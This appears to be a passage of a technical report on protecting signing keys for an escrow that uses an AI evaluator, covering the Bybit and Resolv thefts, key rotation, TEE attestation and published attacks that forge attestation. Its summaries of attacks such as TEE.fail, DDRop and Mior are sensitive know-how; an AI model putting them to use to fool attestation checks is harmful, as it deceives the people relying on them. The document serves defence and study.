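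The code behaved normally for Safe's other customers, but when one of Bybit's signers prepared a transaction, it sent a different one to the signer's device. On 21 February the signers approved an instruction that replaced the program controlling the cold wallet with one written by the attackers, who then emptied the wallet. The signers believed they were approving a routine transfer to a wallet used for daily business.

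*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs what the signers probably saw. The web page would have displayed the intended transfer. Depending on the model, the hardware wallet would have shown either an unreadable code or a list of fields, one of them a long string of digits and letters. The most important visible difference was that the operation-type field contained a 1, where an ordinary transfer has a 0. Even a careful signer might have accepted that, because Bybit had deliberately approved an operation of the same type in January. Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis told *Communications of the ACM* that the signers had not checked the full details on the device (*Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*).

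The Resolv attackers added themselves to the authorised callers, and the Bybit attackers changed the contents of requests made by authorised people. Neither group extracted a key or broke the multi-signature scheme. Bybit's requirement for three signatures didn't help because all the signers relied on the same web page.

Something similar may have happened at Binance, another exchange, in October 2026. Syed and colleagues cite preliminary statements in which the company estimated unauthorised withdrawals at about $6.3 billion and reported no evidence of leaked private keys. The investigation was still under way, so it is uncertain how the attackers got in.

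### Which remedies would have stopped these thefts?

Both companies already kept their keys in hardware, so the useful remedies are those that control what the hardware signs.

One proposal is to make requests readable. In a *structured message*, each piece of information has a labelled field, such as "recipient" or "amount", which a device can display instead of a hash. Bybit's wallet already used a standard for this, EIP-712, but the dangerous instruction was nested inside one field, and the standard doesn't specify how to decode that field's contents. Rivas and colleagues suggest that a simpler wallet, able to make only ordinary transfers, could have shown every request in plain words. At Resolv, nobody looked at a screen before the key was used, so a readable format would have helped only if a program had read the request and could refuse it.

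People also misjudge requests they can read. In *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, Qin and Duan (2026) showed eight simulated signing screens to 30 people, most of them experienced. Forty per cent said they would sign a phishing request, and the same share said they would grant unlimited spending rights. In a separate experiment with 128 people, those who saw a plain-language explanation of each request were better at spotting risky ones. This is good evidence for clearer screens, provided the explanation comes from a machine the attacker doesn't control. On Safe's altered page, an explanation could have described the fake transfer rather than the request being signed.

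With a *second, independent decoder*, signers don't have to rely on one page. In *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack*, the security company Trail of Bits recommends that signers run a checking program on a separate, secure workstation and compare the hash it calculates, byte by byte, with the one on the hardware wallet. At Bybit, the program would have calculated the hash of the intended transfer, while the wallet would have displayed the hash of the attackers' instruction. If the signers had compared the hashes every time, the mismatch would very probably have exposed the fraud.

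Syed and colleagues propose an automatic version. The customer confirms the recipient and amount to a separate service, which sends those details straight to the signers. Each signer decodes the exact bytes awaiting signature, compares them with the customer's instructions and stops if anything differs or is unclear. It also calculates the hash itself, so that nobody can switch the transaction after the check. In a test with artificial requests, their prototype rejected all 1,200 bad ones and accepted all 3,000 good ones. It did not decode real blockchain transactions, which is the hard part. Malicious requests passed when the researchers compromised the service that records customers' instructions.

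A decoder at Resolv could have read the deposit from the blockchain and detected a request for 50 million tokens against $100,000. But the attackers could call AWS KMS directly, so they would have bypassed a decoder that ran on another server and was only advisory. To stop them, the decoder would have needed its own key or a share of a threshold key, and the contract would have had to reject any request signed without it.

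*Quorum approval for key use* gives mixed results. It would have helped Resolv considerably, because the attackers would have had to compromise a second approver. Bybit had a quorum, but it failed because none of its members checked the request independently. Syed and colleagues therefore require every group of signers large enough to approve a transaction to include at least one honest participant who verifies it separately. Under a 3-of-5 rule, three signers need their own decoders, because if only two had them, the other three could approve a forged payment.

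At Resolv, a *per-key limit* of one million tokens a day would have blocked both of the attackers' transactions. A limit on the number of signatures would not have helped, because the attackers needed only two. AWS KMS can't count tokens when it receives only a hash, so another component has to enforce the limit, such as the contract itself, where Resolv now plans to add caps. Bybit needed a limit on the kind of operation. A limit on the amount would have failed there, because the instruction that the signers approved transferred no money. It replaced the wallet's program, so the old program's limits no longer applied. Trail of Bits recommends disabling the type of instruction that the attackers used, or accepting it only for one approved program.

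Such a limit can fail if the signer updates the running total too late. Suppose a key may approve $100,000 a day and the signer updates the total only after each payment arrives. An intruder could send 50 requests for $100,000 at the same moment, and the signer might approve them all because the recorded total would still be zero. In the design by Syed and colleagues, the system reserves the money before signing and rejects any request that would take the reserved total over the limit. Their prototype stayed within its budget in 20 trials of 64 simultaneous requests each. They caution that if the budget renews every hour, a thief can still take the full amount every hour.

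*Separate administrators for key policy* would have addressed the step that gave the Resolv attackers the key. Resolv had refused several of their attempts to obtain signing rights, but a role that can rewrite a key's policy can in effect use the key. This weakness is common. cloudonaut's *KMS Key Policy Privilege Escalation* describes how a user of an Amazon account can sometimes take control of a key whose policy names only somebody else. Datadog Security Labs found a similar problem in Microsoft's Azure, where people with a role for managing key vaults could change who could open them. Microsoft decided that this was not a vulnerability and updated its documentation to explain the risk. A company can protect itself by putting policy changes under a separate account, requiring two people to approve them and raising an alarm at every change.

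Nobody at Bybit changed who was allowed to sign, so putting separate administrators in charge of that would not have helped. But the same three signatures were enough to approve a routine transfer or to replace the wallet's whole program. If replacing the program had required different people using a different procedure, the instruction disguised as a transfer would have failed.

### Replacing a key

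*Rotation* means replacing a key with a new one, usually on a schedule, and *revocation* means telling everyone to stop trusting the old one. Both help when a key has been copied, but they do little against an intruder who uses the key where it is stored, because that intruder can probably use its replacement too. For Resolv, the urgent step was to remove the attackers from the cloud account.

Key owners can plan a routine rotation so that few people notice. In April 2026, GitHub (2026) added a new public key to the key file for one of its Linux programs, five months before the old key was due to expire. Users who fetched the file in that period trusted both keys. GitLab (2026) instead extended the life of a signing key in February 2026, because a new one would have forced every user to replace the key they trusted.

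A few weeks later, on 18 May, GitHub discovered that a malicious code editor add-on had compromised an employee's device and the attacker had copied internal repositories. The attacker claimed to have copied about 3,800, which GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) calls broadly consistent with its findings. GitHub began replacing its most important passwords and keys the same day. On 26 May it announced that it was also replacing the key that signs updates for Enterprise Server, the version of GitHub that companies run on their own machines. GitHub described this as a precaution and did not report that anyone had stolen the key.

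Each customer's administrator then had to run a script on every server. GitHub's *Rotating the signing key for upgrade packages* explains that the script deletes the old public key before it installs the new one, so update files already downloaded stop working. GitHub didn't re-sign versions older than 3.16. Customers on version 3.13 or earlier have to upgrade to at least 3.14 before running the script. If they run it sooner, they can't install any upgrades. Until an administrator runs the script, the server still trusts the old key, and a thief who had copied it could sign a malicious update that the server would accept. GitHub told customers to download updates only from its official site, which reduces that danger.

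Under the OpenPGP standard, a key's signatures remain valid if its owner revokes it as retired, but they all become suspect if the owner marks it as compromised (The Hacker News, 2026). A thief with the key could backdate a forgery, so software cannot safely accept old signatures while rejecting new ones. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, revoked a signing key in August 2026 after somebody mistakenly stored an unencrypted copy in a private code repository. Mozilla found no sign that an outsider had seen the copy, but it marked the key as compromised, so older downloads of Firefox for Linux no longer pass the signature check.

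Revoking keys can be slow even for specialists. Krebs (2026) reports in *Lessons Learned from CISA's Recent GitHub Leak* that CISA, America's cybersecurity agency, took more than 48 hours to cancel cloud keys that a contractor had published online. The agency blamed the complexity of its systems and advised others to rehearse revoking keys.

An escrow operator who suspects that someone has copied the signing key must get every executor to reject that key immediately, without the period in a planned rotation when both the old and new keys work. Any genuine decision that the executor has not yet carried out must be signed again with a new key. If the executor is a smart contract, it can switch to a new public key only if its developers included a way to do so. Otherwise, it will keep accepting the thief's signatures for as long as it holds money.

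## How does a server prove which program it is running?

Resolv's key service checked whose credentials came with each signature request, but not which program had sent it. Attestation can identify the program, so that a signer or key service can refuse requests from any server running different software.

To prove which program it is running, a server needs a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a part of the processor that isolates a program and its memory from the rest of the host. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a TEE protects data and code even if an intruder controls the host's operating system. Early TEEs, such as Intel's SGX, isolated a single program. Newer ones protect a whole *confidential virtual machine*, a simulated computer that has its own operating system and shares a physical server with others. In *Confidential LLM Inference*,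 Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) found confidential virtual machines much easier to use for complex software, but using one means trusting everything in its operating system as well.

### How the isolation works

Suppose the escrow's resolver runs in a confidential virtual machine on a rented Intel server, using Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). On an ordinary server, the hypervisor can read and change the memory of every virtual machine. On a TDX server, a small Intel program called the TDX module sits between the hypervisor and the virtual machine, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*.

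When the hypervisor requests a new virtual machine, the processor generates a random key, which it uses to encrypt the machine's data on the way to the memory chips and decrypt it on the way back. As *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) describes, the key never leaves the encryption hardware, and a hypervisor that tries to read the protected memory gets only zeros. The hypervisor can still overwrite that memory, but the processor marks each block that an outsider has changed. If the virtual machine later reads a marked block, the TDX module shuts the machine down permanently. An optional mode adds a 28-bit check code to each block, which also detects changes made directly to the memory chips.

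The resolver still needs a disk and a network connection, and the host controls both. The virtual machine therefore shares part of its memory with the hypervisor to pass data in and out. The resolver should encrypt anything confidential that it puts there and treat whatever it receives as untrusted. The host can also switch the virtual machine off, so a TEE doesn't stop an intruder from blocking a decision.

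### Who checks the server

Someone outside the data centre can't see whether the host really started the resolver in a TEE or is running an altered copy on an ordinary machine. *Attestation* provides evidence, in the form of a hardware-signed statement about the TEE that a remote party can check. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, set out a standard vocabulary for this on behalf of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards:

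- The *attester* produces the evidence. In the escrow, this is the resolver's virtual machine.
- The *verifier* evaluates the evidence. This could be a service run by an auditor whom both the buyer and the supplier accept.
- The *relying party* acts on the verifier's conclusion. Here it is the signer, which should sign only decisions that come from an approved resolver.

The verifier relies on two other parties. An *endorser*, here Intel, vouches for the hardware. A *reference value provider* supplies the hashes of approved software, known as *reference values*. For the escrow, the provider might be the company that develops the resolver.

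One organisation can fill several of these roles, but combining them may defeat the purpose of attestation. If the pipeline's operator runs the verifier and also chooses the reference values, the operator can add the hash of an altered resolver to the approved list, and that resolver will pass attestation.

### Measuring the software as it starts

A *measurement* is a cryptographic hash of the software and settings loaded into a TEE. TDX keeps its measurements in five protected registers, each holding one 48-byte hash.

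The hypervisor first copies the virtual machine's firmware, the first code to run, into protected memory. The TDX module hashes the firmware in 256-byte blocks, along with each block's address. Once the firmware is complete, the module locks the first register, which holds the hash, for the life of the virtual machine. A malicious hypervisor can load different firmware, but the register will then contain a different hash.

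The other four registers start at zero and record what happens afterwards. Software in the virtual machine can change them only by *extending* them:

new value = SHA-384(old value followed by new data),

where SHA-384 is a standard hash function. Before the firmware starts the operating system's kernel, it extends a register with the kernel's hash. The operating system can do the same before it starts the resolver. According to *Intel TDX Demystified*, one register conventionally covers the firmware's settings, a second the kernel and its start-up options, and a third the applications. The fourth is spare. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026) uses it to record the settings and public key of the program that handles attestation.

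Each program records the hash of the next one before handing over control, so an altered resolver's hash is already in the register when it starts running. The resolver can't erase that entry. To restore the approved value, it would have to find data that, combined with the current value, hashed to the approved one, which isn't feasible.

### From a measurement to an accepted decision

The verifier can now ask the resolver's virtual machine for proof:

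1. The verifier sends a *nonce*, a random number that it has not used before. Without one, an intruder could save a report from the approved resolver, replace the program and keep presenting the old report.
2. The virtual machine passes the nonce to the TDX module and requests a report. The report contains the registers, the version numbers of the platform's security software and 64 bytes that the virtual machine may fill as it likes. The nonce goes in those bytes. The processor adds a check code, using a key that only it has.
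3. No other computer can check that code. The virtual machine therefore sends the report to Intel's Quoting Enclave, a separately protected program on the same host, which checks the code and signs the report with its *attestation key*. Intel calls the signed report a *quote*.
4. The verifier checks the signature, the nonce and the certificate chain. The processor's own key certifies the attestation key, and Intel certifies the processor's key. The verifier also makes sure that nobody has revoked a certificate in the chain.
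5. The verifier compares the platform's patch level with Intel's list, to see whether the server has the latest security fixes.
6. The verifier compares the registers with the reference values for the approved resolver.

If everything matches, the verifier signs a result and the signer accepts the resolver's decisions. Birkholz and colleagues make refusal the default, so a resolver that sends no evidence gets no signature. The checks are reliable only if nobody has stolen an attestation key, since a thief could use it to sign a false report.

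The patch level can be out of date. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* says that the company tries to issue security updates for the platform twice a year and that verifiers must refresh their copies of Intel's data at least every 30 days. A verifier that downloads the data the day before Intel announces a flaw could keep accepting vulnerable servers for almost a month.

Owners can also update the TDX module while virtual machines are running. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a quote has separate fields for the patch level at launch and the current patch level. The verifier should check both, because an intruder may have exploited a flaw in the old module before the owner fixed it.

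The virtual machine could also change just after producing a report. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that no scheme eliminates this risk, so the relying party has to decide how old a result it will accept. For a $1 million payment, the signer could reasonably require a new attestation for each decision.

### Linking a key to the program

A successful attestation shows that the approved resolver was running when it received the nonce. The signer must also verify that a decision arriving a minute later came from that resolver, which the resolver can prove with its own key.

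When the resolver starts, it generates a key pair inside the TEE and puts a hash of the public key in the report's 64 free bytes. The hash is usually 32 bytes, which leaves room for a 32-byte nonce. By checking the quote, the signer verifies that the program with the approved measurement supplied this public key. The resolver then signs each decision with the private key, and the signer rejects any decision without a valid signature.

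The same method can protect an encrypted connection. *Intel TDX Demystified* describes a version in which the server puts the quote into the certificate it presents at the start of the connection. The client then checks that the hash in the quote matches the key the server is using. This check is meant to prevent a relay attack, in which an intruder presents a genuine attestation from one machine while the client is connected to another.

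All of this depends on the approved program keeping its private key secret. If the resolver has a maintenance command that exports the key, an intruder can use that command and then sign decisions from any computer.

### Releasing a secret only to approved software

Some secrets, such as the resolver's password for the shipping line's tracking page, have to survive a restart. The resolver can't keep them in memory, which is lost when the virtual machine shuts down. Its developers shouldn't put them in the launch image either, because the host loads that image and can read it.

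With *attestation-gated key release*, a separate key service holds the secret and a list of approved measurements. The resolver sends a quote containing the hash of its new public key. If the quote passes every check, the service encrypts the secret with that public key and sends it back. An intruder on the host can copy the reply but can't decrypt it.

Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* applies this to an AI company that licenses a model to a customer. The company gives the customer the model's encrypted weights, and a key service releases the decryption key only to one approved program, started with the approved options. NVIDIA's *Attestation* page describes a design in which the service checks evidence from both the main processor and the AI chip before releasing a secret.

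This would have helped Resolv only in part, because attackers who could edit its key policy could also have deleted a requirement for attestation.

The list of approved measurements needs similar protection. Every software update produces a new hash, and whoever adds it to the list can also approve a malicious version. Oasis' *Attestation Is not Enough* points out that an earlier approved version may have leaked keys before an update fixed it. Removing the old version from the list doesn't recover the secrets it has already received, so an operator who discovers such a fault should replace the secrets as well as the program.

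One measurement may also cover several programs. Confidential AI runs many programs on each virtual machine in separate packages called containers, which start after the launch measurement. Two containers on the same machine have the same attestation, so a key service that checked only the launch measurement would give either one the other's secrets. The company had to add a separate way to identify each container. An escrow operator who put the resolver and evaluator on one virtual machine would have the same problem.

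### How AMD, Amazon and NVIDIA compare

Other manufacturers use the same basic method, but they differ in what they isolate and whom the customer has to trust.

| System | What it isolates | What signs the report | Who vouches for the signing key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | Intel's Quoting Enclave on the host | Intel |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | A small security processor on the main chip | AMD |
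| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A small virtual machine split off from one the customer rents | Amazon's Nitro system | Amazon |
| NVIDIA confidential GPUs | The memory and state of an AI chip | The chip itself | NVIDIA |

AMD's SEV-SNP is the closest to TDX, and Chrapek and colleagues describe the two as having similar security mechanisms. SEV-SNP hashes the launch image but has no equivalent of TDX's four run-time registers. Customers can include the hash of the kernel in the launch image, or use a *virtual TPM*, a simulated security chip that keeps an append-only record of later software. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes a service that checks a quote from the virtual TPM on AMD machines and returns a token, which the customer compares with their own policy. If the cloud operator runs the virtual TPM outside the TEE, the customer has to trust the operator to record later software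 correctly.

AWS Nitro Enclaves protect a program from the customer's administrators and from an intruder on the customer's main virtual machine. AWS KMS can also restrict the use of a key to an enclave with an approved measurement. But Amazon runs the data centre, provides the isolation and signs the report. A buyer who fears a dishonest Amazon employee therefore gets less protection from Nitro Enclaves than from TDX or SEV-SNP, where a different company vouches for the hardware.

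### Why a GPU's attestation depends on the main processor

The evaluator needs more than a protected main processor, because large AI models usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains how NVIDIA's GPUs attest. Each GPU generates an attestation key from a secret built into its hardware and measurements of its firmware. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates leading to NVIDIA's root certificate, then checks the signature on the report, and finally compares each measurement with an approved list. NVIDIA also offers verification as an online service. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the results include whether the nonce and the measurements match.

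Those measurements identify the GPU's firmware and driver, the software that controls it, but not the evaluator program, which runs on the main processor, chooses the model and supplies the prompt. A genuine GPU will carry out an unapproved program's calculations just as accurately, so the GPU's report alone can't show that the approved evaluator judged the shipment.

The connection between the two chips also needs protection. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) notes that without confidential mode, the hypervisor could read the data passing between them. In confidential mode, the chips encrypt this data with shared keys. The main processor must keep its copy of the keys somewhere the host can't read, so NVIDIA's H100 needs a confidential virtual machine based on TDX or SEV-SNP.

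*C8s* (2026), which describes Confidential AI's system, calls the main processor the "trust anchor" for this reason. The verifier first establishes that the approved software is running in the virtual machine. That software can then check the GPU and send it the evidence and prompt over the encrypted connection. The combined attestation covers both chips, but it identifies the AI model only if the measured software also checks the model's weights.

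Encrypting the connection doesn't necessarily encrypt the GPU's memory. Chrapek and colleagues point out that the H100 leaves its memory unencrypted. The chip instead blocks the host from accessing it, which gives less protection against someone who can tamper with the hardware.

### What a measurement leaves out

A resolver may download its prompt or its list of evidence sources after it starts. The measurement stays the same whatever the resolver downloads, so an intruder who can't alter the resolver may be able to edit the prompt file. The developers can prevent this by including the file's hash in the approved program and having the program reject any other file. Or the program can extend a register with the file's hash, so that the verifier can check it. Neither method detects code that an intruder inserts into a running program, as happened at LayerZero.

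*Unmeasured settings* can be equally dangerous. For example, the host might tell the resolver at start-up which web address to use for the port's register. If no measurement register records that address, the host can substitute a fake website without changing the measurement. The clock is another example. Birkholz and colleagues warn that many TEEs have no trustworthy clock of their own. A host that sets the time back could make an expired decision seem current, so a resolver should get the time from a source that signs it.

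A measurement also doesn't show whether the approved program has bugs. If the resolver treats estimated arrival dates as actual ones, every genuine copy will do the same and still pass attestation. A more serious bug might let a malicious web page run code inside the virtual machine and use the resolver's keys. Reviewers can look for such bugs in the source code, but they also need a way to confirm that the approved hash came from the code they read.

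### Rollback

Attestation doesn't show whether the program's saved data is up to date. The resolver has to save its records on the host's disk to keep them across restarts. Encryption prevents the host from reading or editing those records, but the host can still replace them with an older copy.

Suppose that on 1 June the resolver saves a record that the goods have arrived and nobody has objected. On 3 June, before any payment, the port corrects its register, the buyer files a dispute and the resolver puts the payment on hold. The supplier has bribed an administrator at the data centre, who kept a copy of the disk from 1 June. The administrator shuts down the virtual machine, restores the old copy and restarts the machine. The resolver passes attestation, gets its decryption key and opens a record that is genuine but two days old. It finds no dispute and sends a decision to pay the supplier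 $1 million.

This is a *rollback* attack. The program never changed, so every measurement matches. Oasis gives the example of restoring an old account balance.

The usual defence is to number each saved record and keep the latest number somewhere the host can't reset. Oasis, which runs a blockchain for such purposes, recommends keeping it on a blockchain, but an independent company could also keep it. When the resolver restarts, it requests the latest number and rejects any older record. The request should include a nonce so that the host can't replay an old reply.

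The same counter can stop the host from starting two copies of the resolver and sending notice of the dispute to only one. Each copy would have to claim the next number before sending a decision, and the service would accept each number only once.

This defence makes the resolver depend on another service, so an attacker can delay decisions by cutting the connection to it. A crash at the wrong moment can also leave the saved record and the counter out of step, and someone then has to work out which is correct. For the escrow, recording the dispute in the smart contract that holds the money may be simpler. The contract can then block payment while the dispute is open, even if the resolver has lost its record of it.

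### What confidential AI costs

Confidential computing usually slows a well-configured model by only a few per cent, but a poor configuration can cause a much larger slowdown. In 2025, Chrapek and colleagues measured a 4–8% loss of throughput, the amount of text produced per second, on NVIDIA's H100. The loss shrank as the inputs grew longer and the GPU handled more requests at once. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the newer H200.

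On NVIDIA's B200, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared the same workloads with protection on and off:

| Workload on B200 GPUs | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one GPU, with tuned software | Under 1% in most tests |
| Running a large model on four or eight GPUs, with tuned software | About 1.5–3.6% |
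| Running a model on one GPU, with standard software | 34–39% |
| Training a model on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential AI, which sells confidential inference. They did not measure how long attestation or starting the virtual machine took.

On a single GPU, each command from the main processor took about 12 microseconds longer to arrive, while encrypting the data caused little of the delay. One test sent about 185 commands for every step of text generation, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5. In another test, the GPU sat idle while the system copied its results back. Bundling commands and copying results in the background can remove most of these delays.

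An escrow's evaluator reads long documents and gives short answers, which is a relatively unfavourable workload. When Asad and Grunseid ran a large model on eight GPUs, the loss was about 14% for answers of 256 tokens (a token is roughly a short word) and about 1% for answers of 2,048 tokens. Even a 14% loss would be trivial for a single $1 million decision.

Loading a model takes much longer in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid measured transfer speeds from the main processor to the GPU of 3.5 gigabytes per second, compared with 51.6 without protection. At those speeds, a 120-gigabyte model would take about 34 seconds to load instead of about 2. An operator who wants several different models to judge each shipment would either wait for each one to load or pay for enough GPUs to keep them all loaded.

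## Can whoever controls the server forge that proof?

Researchers have produced false attestations on both Intel and AMD servers, in some cases with less than $1,000 of equipment. Attestation works only if the processor keeps its signing key secret, records the correct measurement and protects the running program from the host. Attacks published since 2024 have defeated each of these protections. Some require someone to open the server and insert a circuit board beside its memory. Others need only control of the host's software, which a TEE is supposed to guard against.

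The table lists the main attacks. DDR4 and DDR5 are two generations of server memory. The BIOS is the motherboard's own software, which runs before the hypervisor.

| Attack | What failed | Access needed | Affected technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Secrecy of the attestation key | Physical | Intel SGX with DDR4 |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Secrecy of the key that certifies attestation keys | Physical | Intel SGX and TDX with DDR5; it also exposed other keys on AMD SEV-SNP |
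| DDRop (2026) | Accuracy of the measurement, isolation of memory | One physical visit, then control of the host | Intel TDX with DDR5; it also affects memory on AMD SEV-SNP |
| Fabricked (2026) | Accuracy of the measurement, isolation of memory | Hypervisor and BIOS | AMD SEV-SNP |
| Mior (2026) | Accuracy of the measurement, isolation of memory | Hypervisor, BIOS and a device such as a graphics card | AMD SEV-SNP |
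| Skyfall (2026) | Secrecy of a virtual machine's data | Hypervisor | AMD SEV-SNP |
| BadAML (2024) | Integrity of the running program | Host software | Confidential virtual machines of any make |

### Reading a signing key from memory traffic

Anyone who can open a server's case can insert an *interposer*, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module, and record the data passing through. The processor encrypts that data, but the same value at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, so an observer can recognise a repeated value without decrypting it. When a program calculates a signature, the pattern of repeated values can reveal the private key it is using.

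According to *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, Intel's earlier design for personal computers did not have this weakness. But that design could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, and Intel gave up some of the protection to reach a terabyte.

In WireTap (2025), researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University used the weakness against Intel's older SGX technology. SecurityWeek reports that they built their interposer from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000 and extracted a server's attestation key within 45 minutes. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying the key came from "a machine in fully trusted status", so a verifier had no reason to reject the key.

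TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5 memory, and therefore to TDX. Chuang and colleagues again spent under $1,000, using tweezers, simple soldering irons and outdated measuring instruments. Earlier research had put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at about $170,000, and some companies that relied on TEEs had argued that only a well-funded laboratory could mount it. Chuang and colleagues recovered the processor's own key, which certifies its attestation keys, from a fully patched Intel server. They could then create their own attestation keys and sign TDX reports on any computer.

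Chuang and colleagues tried this on working systems. BuilderNet uses TDX machines to assemble blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, and handles millions of dollars a month. A dishonest BuilderNet operator could have read confidential settings and traded ahead of users without being detected. The researchers also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and passed NVIDIA's check while running workloads with no TEE protection. One of the two applications they tested was a front end for a language model. An escrow operator with the same equipment could run an altered evaluator on an ordinary machine and still show the buyer valid attestations for both the processor and the GPU.

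### Why one stolen key can vouch for any program

A quote is a signed list of values that the processor normally supplies. A thief who has the key that signs quotes can fill in the approved resolver's measurements, the current patch level, the verifier's nonce and the hash of a public key that the thief created. The verifier finds a valid signature, a fresh nonce and matching measurements, so the signer accepts the thief's decisions, which could come from any program, even one running on a laptop.

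Unless the verifier accepts only particular machines, the attacker can use a key from any genuine server of the same type as the escrow's, including a server bought for the purpose. The key works until the manufacturer revokes its certificate and the verifier downloads the new revocation list. Someone has to discover the theft first, and an operator who took the key from their own server has no reason to report it. After an attack like TEE.fail, revoking one attestation key would not be enough, because the thief could certify another. Intel would have to revoke the certificate of the processor itself.

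AMD designed SEV-SNP to limit the damage when someone breaks an old version of its firmware. Each chip contains a secret fixed at manufacture, and hashes it repeatedly to produce a different signing key for each version, using more rounds for older versions. In simplified form, version 20 receives the result of 235 rounds and version 21 receives the result of 234. An attacker who breaks version 20 can hash its value once more to get version 19's, but can't reverse a hash to get version 21's. A verifier that requires version 21 is therefore safe from that attacker.

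Anyone who has the original secret can defeat this scheme, because it can be used to derive the key for every version. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted it using only software from an EPYC 7413, a chip from Milan, the first generation to support SEV-SNP. They ran their own code on the chip's security processor by exploiting a flaw that AMD had briefly acknowledged in 2021. They then found that AMD had protected the secret against reading but had not properly protected the surrounding circuitry against writing.

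AMD has patched the first step of this attack, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026). But a patch can't change a secret built into the chip, so anyone who extracted one before the patch can still forge reports that show the latest firmware. For a high-value escrow, it would be prudent to refuse Milan chips unless the verifier knows who has controlled the server.

### A genuine signature on a false measurement

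An attacker who can make the processor sign a false measurement doesn't need to steal a key. The DDRop attack (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) does this on Intel TDX. It works because server memory encryption doesn't guarantee *freshness*, so the processor can't tell whether the data it reads is the latest version. *DDRop* compares encrypted memory to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates. If someone stops a new line from being written, the old one still looks valid.

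The DDRop interposer makes selected writes to memory disappear. Its parts cost $159, excluding labour, and it takes minutes to install. The attacker must also control the host's software, but needs physical access to the server only once. Earlier DDR5 interposers could only observe memory traffic, and had to slow the memory down. DDRop runs at full speed, which makes it harder to notice. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that it is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system rather than only read data from it.

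In one test, De Meulemeester and colleagues started their own virtual machine and replaced its launch measurement with that of a legitimate program. Intel's TDX module then issued a valid report containing the false measurement. In the escrow, the operator could use such a machine to run a resolver that always pays the supplier. The four run-time registers would not prevent this, because software inside the virtual machine fills them in and could record the hashes of the approved kernel and resolver while running something else.

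In a second test, the researchers switched somebody else's virtual machine into *debug mode*, a setting that lets the host inspect memory and is off on production machines. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. They then copied the machine's memory in readable form and restored the original setting, so the victim's later attestations looked normal.

TDX's optional mode that adds a check code to each block of memory would stop this second attack but not the first. The code detects data encrypted under another machine's key, but the rogue machine's stale data is encrypted under that machine's own key and has a valid code. DDRop also interferes with memory on AMD servers, but the researchers demonstrated the forged measurement only on Intel.

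### Forging reports without opening the server

Researchers have produced the same result from software on AMD servers. SEV-SNP depends on a table that lists the owner of each block of memory and the kinds of access permitted. The hardware checks this table to keep the hypervisor out of protected virtual machines. A security processor on the chip, running firmware that only AMD can sign, fills in the table when the server starts.

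Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, found that a malicious BIOS could divert some of the security processor's writes away from the table. Start-up appeared to succeed, but the table no longer kept the hypervisor out. The researchers could then forge attestation reports and turn on debug mode for a running confidential virtual machine. They needed control of the hypervisor and BIOS but no physical access. AMD's security model treats both as untrusted, so the attack breaks a protection that SEV-SNP promises.

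Mior is a separate flaw with a similar effect, and the fix for Fabricked doesn't cover it. An attacker can use it to send the security processor's writes to a device they control instead of to memory. XCA's *Mior* (2026), the researchers' own page, explains that the processor's start-up checks still pass. The researchers used a graphics card as the device because its memory could return the expected values if the security processor read them back. An evaluator's host normally has a graphics card to run the model, so needing one wouldn't stop an attacker there.

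The Mior team enabled debugging on a virtual machine that had it disabled, then read and changed its memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). In a second test, the team copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, whose attestation reports then described the harmless software. An intruder could use the first method to change "not arrived" to "arrived" in the evaluator's memory, and the second to replace the evaluator.

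The team tested one chip, an EPYC 9135 from AMD's Zen 5 generation. It considers the two previous generations potentially vulnerable but could not change the BIOS on its machines with those chips. Both tests worked with *ciphertext hiding* switched on, which prevents the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted form of a virtual machine's memory.

Two related attacks from 2026 exploit other faults around the same security processor. In *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026), a hypervisor makes the processor write values the attacker chose. XCA's *Staleus* (2026) describes an attack that makes the security processor and the main cores use different versions of memory, which lets the host read and alter a fully attested virtual machine. With this many separate flaws in one mechanism, Mior is unlikely to be the last.

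Intel's equivalent has not been shown to be safer against a malicious host. Schlüter and colleagues considered examining it too, but gave up because Intel's checking mechanism is proprietary and undocumented. AMD publishes much more about its design, so researchers may have found its faults more easily.

### Changing the program after an accurate measurement

According to *BadAML*, a malicious host can run arbitrary code inside an attested virtual machine without forging a report. When the machine starts, the host gives it tables describing its hardware, through an old industry standard called ACPI. The tables can contain small programs, which the operating system runs, so the host can put its own code there. The launch measurement may be accurate and still not cover the tables. A resolver with the approved hash could therefore start normally and then run the intruder's instructions.

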